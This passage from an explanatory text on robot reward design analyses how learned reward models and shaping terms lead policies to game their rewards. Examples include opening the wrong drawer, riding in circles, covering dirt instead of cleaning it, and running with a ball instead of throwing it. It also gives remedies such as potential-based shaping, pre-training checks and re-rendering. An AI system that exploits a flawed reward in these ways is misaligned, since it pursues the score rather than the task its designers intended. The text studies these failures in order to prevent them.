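Luo and colleagues started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further with Robometer as the reward. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and the robot's only reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the last frame. Each training run took 5,040 attempts.

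As a control, they trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm and number of attempts, but rewarded it for true completion, measured as the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. They also tried RoboReward and the full reward recipe that Liang and colleagues recommend for Robometer. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy.

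| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's full recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer as the reward, the robot opened the right drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong one more often, by about the same amount. The increase appeared in all five runs. With true completion as the reward, the change in wrong-object failures was small enough to be chance. Since everything except the reward was the same, the reward must have caused the difference.

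The full recipe ends an attempt as soon as the success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of failures involving the wrong object but only 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm in front of a matching cabinet, with no further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
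| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would see it rise from 10.8% to 17.5% and miss that the robot opened the wrong drawer in 29 of 120 trials, up from 10. The gap between the two trained policies is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain even though its direction is fairly clear.

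### How a good accuracy figure hid the fault

Developers normally test a reward model before using it, often by measuring its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

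Both figures can be true because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that got nowhere, and against those the AUROC was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The 72 wrong-object failures make up only 17% of the total, so they hardly affect the overall figure. On a second cabinet layout with a different starting policy, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes (0.372), but the overall figure was still 0.813.

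Luo and colleagues also scored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell to almost zero, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored higher (0.747) than attempts that opened the top one (0.602).

This qualifies the correlation that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Average accuracy may be a good guide to policy quality when the errors are spread out, but it is a poor one when they are concentrated in a kind of failure that the robot can easily learn to repeat.

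### Why both outcomes become more common

Robometer scored wrong-object failures slightly lower than successes but far higher than everything else the robot was doing, so these failures increased.

Suppose training balances a high average reward against staying close to the starting policy. Write qᵢ for the share of attempts that end in outcome i before training, pᵢ for the share afterwards and rᵢ for the outcome's score, and assume that all attempts with the same outcome score the same. The quantity to maximise is

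Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the shares haven't changed and grows as they move away from their starting values, so a larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. Because the shares must add up to 1, one outcome can gain only if another loses. At the best point no such swap helps, which means that rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the same for every outcome. Solving for pᵢ gives

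pᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each outcome's share by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

This example uses β = 0.5. The starting shares are close to those in the drawer task, but the scores are invented.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 34% |
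| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 41% |

The robot learned to succeed twice as often, but it also learned to open the wrong drawer nearly twice as often, while other failures became less common. This happened even though the reward model ranked all three outcomes correctly.

When β is large, the formula is approximately

pᵢ ≈ qᵢ × (1 + (rᵢ − average score)/β)

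so an outcome grows if it scores above the average of all attempts. In the example the average starts at 0.38, well below the wrong drawer's 0.75. If training pushed harder, the wrong drawer would keep gaining until the average passed 0.75, and after the step in the table it is still only 0.54.

If wrong-object failures get the highest scores, hard training eventually turns successes into failures too, though the falling success rate would at least alert the developer. Luo and colleagues saw successes turn into failures in a more restricted experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the arm. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

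The formula fits the main experiment reasonably well. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts, with β set to match the reward gain that training had reached. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2. When the reward was instead a small classifier trained to recognise success, the formula predicted a 33.3-point gain in success, but the policy gained only 15.9. Real training can't reach every mixture of outcomes, and it can produce movements that the starting policy never made, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

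### Predicting the result on a stacking task

A stronger test is to predict the result before training. Luo and colleagues did this with a second simulated task, in which the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a cube of nearly the same red stands nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour. Stacking the wrong cube was therefore an alternative to stacking the right one, and the relevant comparison was between their scores.

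Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. When the wrong cube was there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase with these scores as the reward. They rose from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, the researchers predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0%. In a third arrangement, which alternated between the near-red cube and a blue one, wrong stacks also fell from 18% to 0%, as predicted. When the reward was true success, wrong stacks disappeared in all three arrangements.

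These predictions depended on knowing how the starting policy chose its cube. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks still averaged about 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts. Because the rule from the drawer task compares a failure with the overall average, it would have wrongly predicted an increase.

### Checking the reward before training

The same reasoning gives a check that a developer can run on a candidate reward:

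1. Run the starting policy, between 120 and 512 times in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

In the drawer task, Robometer's reward averaged 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so it fails the check. On a real robot, a person can label videos, which is far less work than judging the 5,040 attempts of a training run. Robometer also failed on the real videos, where its reward averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

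But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and several share a starting policy. The check also works only if the developer thinks of the failure in advance and the starting policy commits it at least occasionally. If a robot learns to hover in front of the camera only halfway through training, its early attempts will contain no hovering to score. The developer would have to repeat the check as the policy changes.

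### Putting the other objects back

If a reward fails the check, training more gently only slows the problem. Luo and colleagues tried a different fix, which works in simulation. After each attempt, they restored the recorded scene, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the eight frames again. The arm and the named object stayed as the attempt had left them. Robometer then scored the new frames.

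The edited frames show the arm moving as it did when it opened the upper drawer, but the drawer stays still. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, there were no more wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

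The edited frames also help separate the robot's motion from the outcome. They keep the arm's movements and remove only the change to the wrong drawer, and they receive about as little reward as an ordinary failure. So in this task Robometer was mainly rewarding the open drawer, even though it was the wrong one, rather than the pulling motion. The hovering hand is a clearer case of rewarded motion, because the object hadn't changed at all.

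Training with a simpler repair, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

Re-rendering has its own drawbacks. It needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It would also hide side effects, since a glass that the arm knocked over would be standing again in the edited frames. And some tasks require the robot to move an object that isn't named in the instruction, such as a box in front of the cup, so putting the box back could make a good attempt look impossible.

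The other option is to train on labelled attempts. On the second cabinet layout, Luo and colleagues trained the small success classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had labelled. Using it as a reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's did not help further. A classifier trained on a few hundred labelled attempts at the actual task worked better here than a general model trained on a million videos, although it would be no use for a different task.

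## Rewarding approach, speed and progress

As with the Lego arm, a robot learns nothing from a reward for success until it succeeds at least once. This is true whether a simulator or a trained network computes the reward. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, and a robot acting at random gets each one right a quarter of the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts.

Designers therefore also reward movements that usually lead to success, such as a hand approaching a cup. These motion rewards can greatly reduce the practice a robot needs, but each one builds in an assumption about how to do the task.

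### What the usual terms assume

Here are three common terms, with typical formulas. In the second, v is the body's velocity, v* is the commanded velocity and σ sets how much error to tolerate.

| Term | Typical formula | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-to-object distance | −‖x_hand − x_object‖ | The hand should go straight to the object |
| Velocity tracking | exp(−‖v − v*‖²/σ²) | The body should hold a steady speed |
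| Foot air time | (time in the air − 0.5 s), each time a foot lands | Long steps are better than short ones |

The distance term works well on an open table. But if a box stands between the hand and the cup, the hand has to move away from the cup to get round it, which lowers the reward. A learner that improves by small changes may leave the hand pressed against the box. The term also favours using the hand even when another part of the robot would do. An arm that could easily nudge a drawer shut with its elbow still earns more by bringing its fingers to the handle.

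Velocity tracking penalizes a robot for departing from the commanded speed, even when it has good reason to. With σ² = 0.25 and a command of 1 metre per second, a robot earns a reward of 1 per step at the commanded speed, 0.37 at half that speed and 0.02 standing still. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, point out that a robot needs to change speed before and after jumping over a gap, and should be free to slow down or stop in dangerous places.

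The air-time term is there partly to correct a side effect of velocity tracking. Rudin and colleagues explain that a robot rewarded for a steady velocity tends to take many tiny steps, which keep its body from rocking, so designers also reward it for keeping its feet in the air longer or lifting them higher. With the formula above, a step of 0.7 seconds earns 0.2 and a step of 0.2 seconds loses 0.3. But a four-legged robot could also hold one leg up for three seconds while hobbling on the others, and earn 2.5 when the foot finally lands. The designer would then need to add another term or cap this one.

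### Hovering near the object

Suppose a robot earns 1 − d points at every step, where d is the distance in metres from its hand to a cup. If the hand stops 5 cm away and stays there for 100 steps, the robot earns 95 points without touching the cup. The Lego arm that kept holding its brick had the same problem, but this robot doesn't need to pick anything up.

Using −d instead penalizes every step, which encourages the robot to finish, but also to end the attempt in some other way. With d in metres, a walking robot that starts 5 metres from its target and covers 2 cm per step would lose more than 600 points by walking there. If a fall ends the attempt, it would lose about 5 points by falling on the first step.

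The alternative is to reward the robot for getting closer rather than for being close. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison of reward terms for robot locomotion, distinguishes direct rewards, which give the current value of some measure at every step, from potential-based rewards, which reward an improvement in it. If the hand starts 60 cm from the cup and stops 5 cm away, it earns 0.55 for the approach and then nothing for hovering. But if the designer forgets to subtract reward when the hand moves away, the robot can earn more by repeatedly backing off and approaching again.

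### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. The program first had to learn to balance, which needed no reward for progress. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998), an article in a Danish physics magazine, describes a learner that received only a punishment for falling. It controlled the force on the handlebars and could lean to either side. In the first 151 attempts, its longest ride was 7 metres. On average it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

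A punishment for falling was enough because a bad rider falls almost at once and so can learn something from every attempt. But a beginner trying to ride to a particular place could wobble about for a very long time without finding it.

For this second task, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, added a reward for progress towards the goal. In early experiments the bicycle learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal and not penalised for moving away.

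Circling was a sensible choice under this reward. Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and the bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it gains. Each lap that takes it to 80 metres from the goal and back to the start earns 20 points. Riding all the way to the goal earns 100 points, but six laps earn 120. Even if the designer added a large bonus for arriving, circling would earn more given enough time.

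*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a boat in a racing video game that had a similar incentive. The boat learned that it could earn the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race.

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's reward needs the same fix as the reward for the vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt. The bicycle should lose as much for going backwards as it gained for going forwards. Course slides from Brown University (2024) state this as the condition that, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero.

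Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), called the potential, which gives every state a number for how promising it is. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

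where γ is the discount factor. This is the same term that made rewards ambiguous for Fu and colleagues, and adding it doesn't change which policy is best.

The proof is short. Over an episode, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, like the sections of a folding telescope, which is why mathematicians call it a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

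total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ = 1 and the robot has returned to its starting state, the two ends are equal and the total is zero. This is the condition in the Brown slides.

If γ is less than 1 and the task has no time limit, γᵀ shrinks towards zero as T grows. As long as Φ stays within some fixed range, the first term disappears and the total is −Φ(s₀). So if G is the ordinary return, the return with shaping is

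G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The robot can't change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the policy that had the highest return still has it. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the sum works out the same way for every path the robot might take, and therefore for the average over paths.

Real attempts usually have a time limit, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains at the end. A hand that is close to the cup when time runs out would have a higher total than one that is far away, even though neither has picked up the cup. The standard remedy is to count the potential as zero once the attempt is over, so that the final step cancels whatever the hand had gained by being close.

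Ng and colleagues also proved that for any extra reward without this form, we can construct a task in which adding it changes the best policy. Such rewards may still work in practice, but nobody can guarantee that they are harmless without knowing more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that weren't differences in potential.

### The loop in numbers

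The table breaks the bicycle's lap into four steps of 10 metres each. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, in metres.

| Distance to goal | Reward for progress only | Potential, γ = 1 | Potential, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 → 90 | 10 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 90 → 80 | 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 80 → 90 | 0 | −10 | −9.1 |
| 90 → 100 | 0 | −10 | −9.0 |

With the reward for progress only, the lap earns 20 points. With the potential and no discounting, it earns nothing.

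In the last column, the extra reward for the first step is 0.99 × (−90) − (−100) = 10.9. The four rewards for the lap add up to 3.94 points after discounting, but the bicycle would earn just as much by standing still. If it stayed 100 metres from the goal, it would earn 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step, and four of those steps also come to 3.94 after discounting.

Riding to the goal doesn't earn more from the potential in the long run either. A bicycle that arrives collects exactly 100 points of extra reward, and the total for one that circles or stands still forever approaches 100. They differ only in the ordinary reward for arriving, as they should.

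A reward that adds nothing in the end can still help a robot learn, because it gives the robot information sooner. Many learning programs keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return expected from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such programs, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting with higher estimates for the states with higher potential. The potential therefore works as an initial guess about which states are good. A good guess speeds up learning, while a bad one, such as a straight-line distance that goes through a wall, slows it down until experience corrects the estimates.

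For a task with several stages, a better guess takes into account the whole remaining route. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022) does this for tasks such as visiting places A, B and C in order. Its potential is based on the distance to the next place plus an estimate of the remaining distance after that, and the state records which places the robot has already visited. The robot still receives its ordinary reward only once, for completing the task. In the experiments, the robot learned considerably faster with this shaping than with the comparison rewards.

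The same idea would work for the cup. Before the robot grips the cup, the distance left is from hand to cup plus from cup to shelf, and afterwards it is only from cup to shelf. If the hand started 40 cm from the cup and the cup was 80 cm from the shelf, the potential would start at −1.2. Reaching the cup would raise it to −0.8, and carrying the cup to the shelf would raise it to 0. If the robot dropped the cup halfway and moved its hand away, the potential would fall again.

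### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem only says that shaping preserves the best policy for the ordinary reward. If that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the mistake.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The ordinary reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. For shaping, Osei used a potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt, or to the bin if the robot is carrying dirt.

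After 500 practice episodes, the robot covered two of the dirty cells and delivered nothing to the bin. The sensor's count was 23 out of a possible 24, though it would have been 20 if the robot had done nothing. The potential could guide the robot to the dirt, but it couldn't make cleaning more rewarding than hiding the dirt. Osei then added penalties for covering dirt and for failing to deliver it, and gave the learner demonstrations of actual cleaning. The new policy used no rugs and delivered two of the four pieces. All the training used one layout, so the result illustrates the theorem's limits but doesn't show how often they matter.

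The guarantee also doesn't cover terms that aren't differences in potential. These include the usual form of velocity tracking, which rewards a robot at every step that it holds the right speed, as well as air time and energy penalties. A designer could rewrite the tracking reward as a potential, so that the robot earned something only when its speed got closer to the command. But the tracking reward could then no longer define the task, because every speed would be equally good if nothing else in the reward favoured the right one. Anything the designer wants for its own sake has to go in the ordinary reward.

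The theorem concerns the best possible policy, but training usually stops at one that is good but not optimal. Two potentials with the same best policy can therefore lead a neural network to learn quite different policies. The size of the potential also matters, because a large one can outweigh the ordinary reward early in training.

### Walking at a set speed or arriving by a deadline

Rudin and colleagues tested what happens when a designer gives up velocity tracking altogether. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, to reach a target position by a deadline. In each practice episode, the robot had six seconds to reach a point between 1 and 5 metres away. It knew where the target was and how much time remained. Its task reward was

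r = (1/T_r) × 1/(1 + d²) during the last T_r seconds, and 0 before that

where d is the distance from the robot's body to the target and T_r was 1 second. It made no difference to this reward how the robot got there.

They compared this with two other policies, one that tracked a commanded velocity and one that received the same position reward throughout the episode instead of only in the last second. The table gives the hardest version of each type of terrain on which each policy succeeded at least 95% of the time in simulation.

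| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Position, all the time | Position, at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height of stairs | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Height of random steps | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | 0.20 m |
| Length of obstacles | 0.35 m | failed | 0.85 m |
| Width of gap | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Depth of pit | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The robot with a deadline learned to leap over gaps and to climb out of a pit by putting its front feet on the edge and pushing up with its back knees. The velocity-tracking robot could handle only gaps and pits that needed small changes to its normal walk.

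Part of this gap comes from the test. The velocity-tracking policy received a constant command to walk forwards at 1 metre per second, even with an obstacle straight ahead. In normal use, a path planner or a person with a joystick would steer the robot round it. Rudin and colleagues, however, also made the test easier for the velocity-tracking policy by counting an attempt as a success even if the robot crashed after covering the distance. The comparison on stairs and slopes is more convincing because the robot needs no steering there, and the deadline policy still did much better.

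The policy in the middle column had the same reward formula and target as the deadline policy, and differed only in the timing of the reward. Under the continuous reward, a robot standing 1 metre from its target, with an obstacle in between, earns half the maximum at every step. If going round the obstacle takes it 2 metres away, its reward falls to a fifth of the maximum. With a deadline, the robot loses no task reward by taking the detour, as long as it arrives in time. The continuous reward also encourages the robot to hurry. Rudin and colleagues didn't try this policy on the real ANYmal, because its aggressive movements could have damaged the machine.

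They argue that a deadline also makes it easier to add penalties for effort and rough movement. Under velocity tracking, the robot often has to choose between moving gently and holding its speed, whereas with a deadline it can move gently on the way. This is mostly right, but the penalties still count towards the same total as the task reward, so if they were large enough, the robot would get the highest total by never setting out.

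### The lunge and the late start

With a deadline, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment if the period in which it earned its reward was too short. In simulation the episode then ended, so a bad landing carried no penalty, but a real robot would have crashed. Rudin and colleagues prevented this by making the reward period long enough that the robot had to stop at the target and stand stably.

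Discounting caused the other problem. Walking incurs more penalties than standing still, and later penalties count for less, so the robot learned to wait as long as possible and then sprint.

Suppose the robot takes 50 control steps per second with γ = 0.99, and that walking to the target takes two seconds and incurs a penalty of 0.01 per step. If it sets off at once, the discounted penalty is 0.63. If it waits three seconds first, the penalty is 0.14. Either way, it reaches the target by the time the reward period begins at five seconds, so it earns the same task reward and waiting gives a higher discounted return.

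To counter this, Rudin and colleagues added a small, fixed penalty whenever the robot moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target. They were using a motion reward to fix a problem with an outcome reward. A robot could avoid the penalty by pacing slowly back and forth, but they don't report that it did.

They also needed help at the start of training, because a robot that never gets near the target earns very little. At 5 metres, the task reward is only 1/26 of its maximum. They temporarily rewarded the robot for moving in the right direction:

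r = cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction to the target

This reward is 1 for moving straight towards the target and −1 for moving straight away, whatever the speed. It isn't a difference in potential, so a robot could collect reward without making progress. For example, it could take nine steps of 1 cm towards the target and then one step of 9 cm back, ending where it started with a gain of 8 points. Rudin and colleagues avoided any lasting harm by removing the term once the task reward reached half its maximum. Switching off an extra reward is a simple alternative to potential-based shaping when the reward is only there to get learning started.

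The resulting policy didn't need an air-time reward, because the robot was free to rock its body and took large steps anyway. Velocity tracking had produced a trot, but this robot developed an uneven gait that carried it diagonally, and it tended to turn round rather than walk sideways or backwards. The direction it favoured varied randomly between training runs. Training was also less reliable. The reward was hard for the learner to predict because it arrived so late, and sometimes a run failed just because of a different random starting point.

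With policies trained this way, the real robot climbed stairs at speed, jumped a 0.6-metre gap and got onto a 0.55-metre box. On the harder terrains it succeeded less often than in simulation. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the software that estimates the robot's position and surroundings, and they needed an external motion-capture system for the climbing policy.

### A plain reward for moving forwards

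In 2017, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* that a simple reward for progress can produce a range of movement skills when the surroundings are varied. They trained simulated bodies, including a humanoid, on obstacle courses with a reward based mainly on forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn where the course required it, without a separate reward for any of these skills.

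A reward for speed in one fixed direction is much safer than the reward that sent the bicycle in circles. If running backwards counts as negative speed, the rewards add up to the net distance travelled in that direction, so a body that returns to its starting point earns nothing overall. But the reward doesn't make the movement look natural. The humanoid ran with its arms flailing, and the reward did little to discourage this as long as it kept moving forwards.

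Velocity commands are still common for legged robots and humanoids, partly because they work easily with a joystick or a path planner. But a command to walk at 1 metre per second doesn't specify what the arms should do, and many humanoid projects now add recorded human movements for the robot to follow.

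## Rewarding resemblance to a reference motion

It is hard to write a formula for how a walking humanoid should swing its arms, but easy to record a person walking. The designer can use the recording as a reference motion and reward the robot at each time step for how closely its movement matches the recording.

The best-known reward of this kind comes from computer animation. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy clips of walks, cartwheels, backflips and other movements. Most of the clips were recorded from people, and each lasted about half a second to five seconds.

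### DeepMimic's formula

The reward at each step is

r = 0.7 × imitation + 0.3 × task

The imitation part is a weighted sum of four terms, with angles in radians and positions in metres.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | exp(−2 × sum of squared joint-angle errors) | 0.65 |
| Velocity | exp(−0.1 × sum of squared joint-velocity errors) | 0.10 |
| Hands and feet | exp(−40 × sum of squared position errors) | 0.15 |
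| Centre of mass | exp(−10 × squared position error) | 0.10 |

A perfect match earns 1 on every term. If each of the humanoid's 12 joints is off by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the pose term is 0.79. At 0.3 radians it is 0.12. A single hand 20 cm out of place cuts the hands-and-feet term to 0.20, but the total reward falls by less than a tenth because that term has a small weight.

The exponential keeps the reward positive, so a character can't gain by falling over to end the attempt. But the curve is nearly flat when the errors are large, so a character far from the reference motion gets almost no reward whichever way it moves, which gives it little guidance.

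Peng and colleagues used two remedies. They started attempts at random points in the clip, so the character sometimes began halfway through a flip. They also ended an attempt as soon as the torso or head touched the ground. Otherwise, a character could fall and then mime the movement while lying on the floor, since many of its joint angles could still match the clip.

Without the random starting points, the character never learned the backflip. It made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. The hop scored 0.730 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the policy trained with both remedies scored 0.791. Presumably the scores are close because the clip also includes a crouch and a landing, which a hop can match fairly well. A developer who looked only at the score could easily have missed that there was no flip.

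### Hitting a target with and without a clip

Peng and colleagues also measured what each half of the reward contributed in two tasks. In one, the character had to hit a randomly placed target with a spinning kick. In the other, it had to hit a target about 3 metres away with a thrown ball, using a recorded baseball pitch as the reference. The ball stayed attached to the character's hand until the simulator released it at a fixed moment. The table gives success rates over 100 trials.

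| Task | Imitation and task | Imitation only | Task only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw | 75% | 5% | 93% |

The imitation reward alone did not encourage aiming, so the character made roughly the recorded movement wherever the target was, and hit the target only when it happened to be in the way.

With only the task reward, the character hit the target with the ball 93% of the time, compared with 75% with both rewards, but it ran towards the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it. This is like the robot that pushed the can instead of lifting it. The higher hit rate is better if the designer only wants the ball to hit the target, but most of those hits shouldn't count if the designer wants a throw.

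For the kick, the clip raised the success rate from 55% to 99%. A spinning kick is hard to discover by chance, so here the imitation reward also helped the character learn the task. Whether a reference motion helps or gets in the way therefore depends on how good the recorded method is for the task, compared with what the learner would find alone. (Most of the results in *DeepMimic* come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

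A reference motion can also be reused on a different body, as long as the new body has a similar shape. Peng and colleagues copied the clips' joint rotations onto a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with almost four times the original character's mass. The original character's running policy failed on Atlas, scoring 0.013, but a new policy trained on the same clip scored 0.846. The transfer is easier because running doesn't require a hand to reach an exact point.

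### Adversarial motion priors

DeepMimic compares the character with one moment of the clip, set by a clock that runs at a fixed speed, so a character that stumbles has to catch up. With several clips, the designer also needs a way to choose between them. Peng and colleagues tried scoring the character at each step against whichever clip it matched best. This worked for five clips of walking and turning, but when the clips showed very different movements, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the character might copy only some of them.

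Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, replaced the comparison with a trained network. The name stands for adversarial motion priors. The network, called a discriminator, receives two consecutive moments of movement and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the character. The character's style reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

where D is the discriminator's output. If the discriminator takes the movement for a recording (D = 1), the reward is 1. If it is undecided (D = 0), the reward is 0.75, and if it recognises the character (D = −1), the reward is 0. Both networks train together, so as the character's movements become more lifelike, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

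The discriminator scores one step of movement at a time, a thirtieth of a second, so the character can combine movements in an order that nobody recorded. Peng and colleagues used 15 clips that showed either walking or punching, never one followed by the other. They weighted the style reward and a task reward equally, and the character learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

The same freedom also lets the policy fail in new ways. A character trained only to copy a front flip tended to shuffle forwards without flipping, which kept it from falling. When Peng and colleagues left joint and body velocities out of the discriminator's input, a character meant to roll could end up holding one pose on the ground. With a large set of clips, a policy may also imitate only a few and ignore others that would suit the task better, a problem known as mode collapse.

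A character can also learn to match the reference style while neglecting the task. In one experiment, the character had to move at a commanded speed of between 1 and 5 metres per second. When trained on recordings of walking, jogging and running, it averaged 0.90 of the maximum task reward. When trained on recordings of walking only, it kept walking when commanded to go faster, and averaged 0.46. If the style and task rewards are weighted equally, a character that walks perfectly and ignores the command still earns half the total reward.

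Tracking a single clip is usually more accurate than using a discriminator. On the walk, the average position error of the joints was 1.8 cm with DeepMimic's reward and 3.0 cm with the discriminator. On the backflip, the errors were 7.6 cm and 15.0 cm. But the discriminator did better on a spin and a sideflip, and it doesn't need a formula for the error.

### Tracking on real humanoids

These experiments were all in simulation. Tracking has since become a standard way to train real humanoid robots, using rewards still close to DeepMimic's.

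Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, compare the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts with the reference. For each of these four quantities the reward is

exp(−average squared error / σ²)

where σ is a typical error. The four terms have equal weight. Three penalties discourage the robot from reaching its joint limits, changing its commands abruptly and hitting itself.

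A real robot drifts when it slips or someone bumps into it. Liao and colleagues therefore move the reference to the robot's position and turn it to face the same way before computing the errors. If someone shoves the robot half a metre to the left, the reference moves with it, and the robot doesn't have to lunge back. As a result, the basic reward covers how the robot moves but not where it ends up. A designer who cares about location can add an optional term for it.

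Liao and colleagues also started practice more often in the parts of a recording where the robot tended to fail. With one set of training settings, their policies learned from recordings several minutes long, and a real humanoid performed jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. To make the robot do useful tasks, they then trained another network on what the tracking policies had learned and steered it with simple cost functions. The real robot could then walk to given points, follow a joystick and avoid obstacles.

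*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) uses a simplified version of DeepMimic's reward. It reports that policies tend to produce jittery commands even when they imitate high-quality motion, because they react too strongly to tiny changes in their input. With a method that limits this sensitivity, a real four-legged robot with an arm on its back hopped while swinging the arm.

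### Copying the carry and dropping the box

If the recording shows a person carrying a box across a room, a humanoid can match every joint angle and still leave the box on the floor. The dung beetle similarly makes the motions of plugging its nest without a ball of dung.

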